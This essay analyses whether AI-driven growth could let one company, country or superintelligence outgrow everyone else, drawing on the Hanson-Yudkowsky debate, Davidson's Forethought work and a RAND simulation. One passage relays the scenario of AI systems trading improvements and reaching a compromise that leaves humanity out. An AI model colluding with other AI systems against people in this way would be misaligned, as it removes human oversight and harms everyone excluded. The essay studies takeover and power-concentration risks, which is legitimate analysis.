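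Very few of the objections would stop growth completely. A task that only people can do would cap growth only if making machines depended on it and nobody ever found a way around it. Customers who wanted nothing more would cap it only if they controlled the factories and had no rivals to fear. To stop growth, a ban would have to last and cover every country able to make the chips and robots. It would be easiest to enforce in the first few years, because a handful of companies in a handful of countries would still own most of the necessary factories.

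## Would one system outgrow everyone else?

Fast growth can happen without one group outgrowing all the others. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, but by the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, Britain's share of world output never rose much above 9%, because other countries copied its machines, bought them, or hired people who could build them. Modern humans spread far more slowly, yet no other human species survived their expansion.

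People debating takeoff often confuse the claim that growth will be very fast with the claim that one project, company or country will capture most of it. If growth is very fast but nobody captures most of it, a superintelligence would expand alongside others of similar strength, which could trade with it or resist it. If one of them does capture most of it, everyone else would be too weak to affect the outcome.

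### A company that keeps its tools to itself

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints blog posts from late 2008 in which Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky argued about the second claim. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results in-house until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries.

The nearest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. Engelbart understood very early that computers could help people build better computers, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few key insights, and that those improvements usually come from a large community of builders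 and users. He asked why a small team with a self-improving AI would do any better.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A word processor might make a researcher seem 20% more productive, but most of the work of inventing happens in the brain, so the part that leads to better tools might improve by only 2%. And if a company produces only 1% of the technology it uses, making its own research 50% more productive advances its technology as a whole only 0.5% faster. An AI system that did the thinking itself could take over more and more of the work that outsiders now do, which would strengthen the loop.

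### A factory that makes its own supplies

In "Total Nano Domination", a post from November 2008, Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to production. He guessed that nobody could take over the world with a modern computer sent back to 1950, because its owner couldn't make a second one without an entire chip industry. A self-copying molecular factory with a library of designs might be enough to do it. Such a factory may never be possible, but the argument applies to any system that makes its own inputs, because its owner can use every improvement immediately and has no suppliers who also sell to rivals.

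He didn't think self-copying machines would automatically produce a winner. Suppose 100 groups are trying to build them and one succeeds a week early. Its machines might spread around the world in two days, but the group would still need weapons or some other means of control, and designing and debugging those could take much longer than a week.

Self-copying might also arrive gradually, with machines that make 50% of their own parts, then 90%, then 99%. A factory that makes 99% of its parts can build a hundred times as many copies from each shipment as one that imports them all, but it can still grow only as fast as the shipments do. By the time one country reached 100%, several others, still armed with nuclear missiles, might be close behind.

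The race becomes less stable if the researchers also run on the machines. Yudkowsky imagined simulated people who think 10,000 times as fast as ordinary ones, so a 50-minute lead gives them about a year of extra research. If they made themselves ten times faster in their first hour, the second hour would give them more than a decade. He didn't think this would happen, and expected somebody to build a dangerous AI first. But the example shows how a small lead could grow before anyone has time to respond, once laboratory results can be used without waiting for a new factory.

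### Why Hanson expected trade to win

Hanson had already argued in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999) that futurists expect far too much self-sufficiency, and he reposted part of the essay in reply. For most of history, small tribes made nearly everything they used. People are now rich because towns, regions and countries specialise and trade. Hanson suspects that our intuitions haven't adjusted to this change, so we imagine space colonies, factories and AI systems that need nobody else. A self-sufficient colony would be easier to build in Antarctica than in space, yet almost nobody wants to build one there. He writes that small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but small groups that trade are too, and the trading groups remain far ahead.

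Manufacturing was then about 15% of GDP, and manufacturing's buildings and machines were about 5% of GDP. Hanson argued that control over individual atoms would directly reduce only the cost of the buildings and machines. To reduce manufacturing's other costs, a single device would have to plan production, check quality, handle waste and recover from errors, which would take far better AI than anyone had. This is a good objection to nanotechnology alone, but it is much weaker against a superintelligence that has nanotechnology.

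A small group could take over only if progress in some powerful field depended solely on advances the group could make by itself. Hanson wrote, "The world has not yet seen a technology fitting this description." In the comments on the repost, he added that automation doesn't require local production, since automated factories could each specialise and send one another parts. Yudkowsky replied that computers can send information anywhere almost for free, yet most do their own calculations instead of sending them to distant specialised machines. Hanson answered that computing and manufacturing are probably both well adapted to present conditions, and that nobody really knows which way future conditions will push them.

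AI would remove part of the reason for specialisation. A person needs years to learn a trade and can master only a few, whereas every copy of an AI system can have the same skills. Other reasons would remain. Large plants are often cheaper to run than small ones, and copper ore and cheap electricity are rarely in the same place.

Events since 2008 have supported each of them on different points. Hanson thought software might become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone made a single program with broad common sense. Instead, companies built general models that write code, translate and answer medical questions. But those companies depend on Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and decades of published research, much as he would have expected.

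### Fast growth that everyone shares

Hanson expects growth to become extremely fast. His IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* divides human history into three eras, each with a fairly steady doubling time. He measures the first by population and the other two mainly by economic output.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era | Number of doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
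| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | About 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times | 10 so far |

If the next speed-up is also between 60 and 250 times, the world economy will double every three weeks to three months. (Hanson writes "from a week to a month", which is faster than his own figures imply.) If the change is as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output will be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after.

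He argues that an improvement in one small sector couldn't cause such a jump. Farming, mining, energy and transport are each a small part of a rich economy, while about two-thirds of income goes directly to wages. He therefore expects the jump to come from machines that can replace most human workers. His later post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, adds that factories can already double physical capital within weeks or months, so growth could take off once they can make workers too. This growth wouldn't require an intelligence explosion, and it would happen across the whole economy, where one group would find it hard to keep the gains to itself.

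In the 2008 debate, Hanson listed conditions that decide how far one competitor can pull ahead. Leads grow when success depends on a few crucial choices, or when each win provides resources for the next. They shrink when information leaks, competitors use the same standards, or firms buy from one another. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other, but farming and industry spread much more evenly. Hanson thinks this is mainly because information had begun to leak more easily. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement, which he thought helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't.

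Three eras contain only two transitions, which is very little data. If we treat the two speed-ups as random draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is an 80% chance that the next transition will speed growth up by a factor of between about 3 and 5,000. The economy might then double anywhere from every five and a half years to every day. Hanson's later post adds animal brains, which doubled in size every 30 million years, and genomes, which doubled every half a billion years. Including those two eras narrows the range to a factor of between 9 and 600, or a doubling time of between 20 months and nine days, but it isn't obvious that genomes, brains and economies belong in the same series.

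The eras may be less distinct than they appear in the table. The human population's doubling time has shortened in several stages since the year 0, which looks more like gradual acceleration than a steady farming era followed by a jump. The history is good evidence that very large speed-ups can happen, but weak evidence about the size or date of the next one. It is also a limited guide to whether AI would spread, because farmers and engineers could move, talk and work for a rival, while the owner of an AI system might be able to stop it from doing any of these.

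### What a head start is worth

Suppose two projects grow in exactly the same way but one starts earlier. Until the leader reaches some limit, its advantage is

advantage = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | 3-month lead | 9-month lead | 2-year lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 years | 1.01 times | 1.04 times | 1.1 times |
| 1 year | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 4 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 8 times | 256 times |
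| 1 month | 8 times | 512 times | 17 million times |
| 2 weeks | 90 times | 740,000 times | More than 10^15 times |

The scenario *AI 2027* assumes that the leading AI company's rivals are three to nine months behind. If output doubled yearly, as Binder estimates for an automated economy, the leader's output would be less than twice its rivals'. If output doubled monthly, the leader's could be hundreds of times larger.

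The biggest numbers in the table couldn't be reached on Earth. Solar power on all the planet's land would allow only about eight doublings of today's energy use, and no country owns all the land. A leader that had filled its territory would have to stop growing, and its rivals could then catch up.

Copying also limits a lead. Suppose followers can always reproduce whatever the leader had six months ago. The leader can then have at most 1.4 times as much as they do if the doubling time is a year, but up to 64 times as much if it is a month. If better AI also speeds up copying, so that it always takes half a doubling time, the ratio never exceeds 1.4, however fast growth becomes. The size of the lead therefore depends on whether copying speeds up as much as growth does. For software it might, because a thief with a fast connection could download a very large model in minutes. Copying a factory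 would take longer, because someone who stole the plans would still have to build it.

Yudkowsky expected AI progress to include "upward cliffs", single discoveries that would let whoever made them pull ahead even if everyone had shared their work until then. He thought the jumps in nanotechnology would probably be less extreme, so projects that shared their work could stay level. Hanson worried that talk of a winner-take-all race could create one, because anyone who expects rivals to seize everything has a reason to stop sharing.

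Sharing improvements among AI systems might not protect people either. Yudkowsky noted that several systems could develop at the same pace, trade improvements and reach a compromise that left humanity out.

### Could one country outgrow the world?

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers whether a country could come to dominate without attacking anyone. If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, one that starts eight times as large stays eight times as large, but under hyperbolic growth the larger economy also grows faster, so its lead widens. In the simplest case, if one economy starts twice as large as another, the smaller one has only doubled by the time the equation for the larger one reaches infinity.

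Trade changes this result, because countries that trade grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the countries producing the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks AI could plausibly raise the United States' share to about 70%, if its position improved as much as Britain's did during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

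No country can make advanced chips alone, so leaving the world market would be expensive. Davidson supposes that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third. An economy would recover in 19 months if it doubled yearly, or in seven weeks if it doubled monthly. This is a strong reply to Hanson, since a country might accept a brief loss in return for permanent dominance. But the threefold loss is only an illustration, and a country that couldn't replace one essential machine might lose much more or stop growing.

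A bloc that excluded everyone else would also set a dangerous example for its own members. If a bloc with 51% of the world economy can leave the other 49% behind, members with 26% can later do the same to those with the other 25%. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or a strong government could prevent such a split.

The objection he takes most seriously is that others could copy the leader's technology. Just by announcing its reasoning model o1, OpenAI made similar systems easier to build. Customers can train their own models on the outputs of an AI system they pay for, and can take apart any robot they buy. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to help German manufacturers build robots, for example, which would then build more robots in Germany. The American government could ban such sales, but American companies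 would lose a great deal of money.

A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that spying and leaks would become much rarer once AI systems had replaced human researchers. On this view, even a small country with a lead of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else as long as nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. The reply doesn't address customers, who may spread more technology than spies do.

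A single company would have to grow more to overtake the rest of the world. In Davidson's example, it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital while everyone else has $400 trillion. If its capital doubled every month, it would overtake them in nine months. If it doubled every year, this would take nearly nine years, and the company would have to keep its lead in AI and avoid government intervention throughout. Davidson considers this unlikely, though he later found it more plausible if a software intelligence explosion happened first.

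*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, simulated two rival economies after one had a head start of 3 to 24 months. In the model, better AI leads to wider use, wider use produces data that improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. After 20 years, the leader was at least 100 times as rich as its rival in 39% to 62% of the simulations, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In 20% to 24%, the forces that close the gap were stronger than those that widen it.

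These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend heavily on the wide ranges from which Sytsma drew the model's settings. One of those ranges makes a technological lead reinforce itself in nearly two-thirds of draws, and those draws produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. A different range would give very different totals. The effect of a longer head start is more informative: it barely changed how often the gap tended to close, although it made the large gaps larger. The final outcome depends more on what happens after the head start, including how easily rivals can copy the leader, than on whether the head start lasted three months or two years.

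The model also suggests that a follower should act early. Sytsma tested strict controls on the leader's chips and supply chains, imposed once the leader was five times as rich as the follower. The strictest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases where the lead came from investment and wider use, but in only 12% of cases where the technology reinforced itself.

### Industry and space

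In their January 2026 podcast for Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill discussed whether a country that lost the race to AGI could still win the industrial race. They thought authoritarian governments might have an advantage in a rapid build-out. They also suggested that an economy twice the size of its rival's could have the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Countries' output has recently taken roughly 30 years to double. The comparison is doubtful for robot factories, though, because they could double output without any new inventions.

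Resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country far ahead for only a few years might claim much of the rest before its rivals got there. In November 2026, Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord* introduced a discussion between Davidson and Avi Parrack of whether the United States could do this even if China pulled ahead on Earth. They considered how SpaceX could give America about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in regular use. The first country to build industry in space could take scarce orbital positions, learn from more attempts, and use material already in space instead of launching everything from the ground. But rivals could jam or hack its spacecraft, or attack its launch sites. Davidson and Parrack also discussed whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence.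 Parrack expects the United States to build that capability but refrain from using it.

### How large are the gaps now?

No AI company has pulled far ahead of all the others in its public models. Within four weeks in late 2025, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model that led on some important tests. Four months after OpenAI first showed a version of its o1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 in mathematics and coding. DeepSeek also published R1's parameters, so anyone with enough chips could run it.

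Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had been about three months behind the best models overall. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the difference between the two estimates suggests how uncertain such measurements are.

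A lead can stay constant in months while growing in ability. If AI progress is now twice as fast as before, as METR estimates for Anthropic, a four-month lead represents as much progress as an eight-month lead used to. Comparisons of released models would also miss a company that, like UberTool, kept its best system for its own research.

Which country leads in AI depends on what we count. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* reports that Chinese organisations employ about 37% of the world's top AI researchers and American ones 32%. China also received nearly 70% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024–2025, although many patents have little value. The United States has far more computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters Epoch could identify, and China 15%.

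China's largest advantage is in industry, where it produces nearly twice as much as the United States. If automated factories doubled their output every year in both countries, an American head start of about one year would cancel that advantage. If China started first, the gap would widen.
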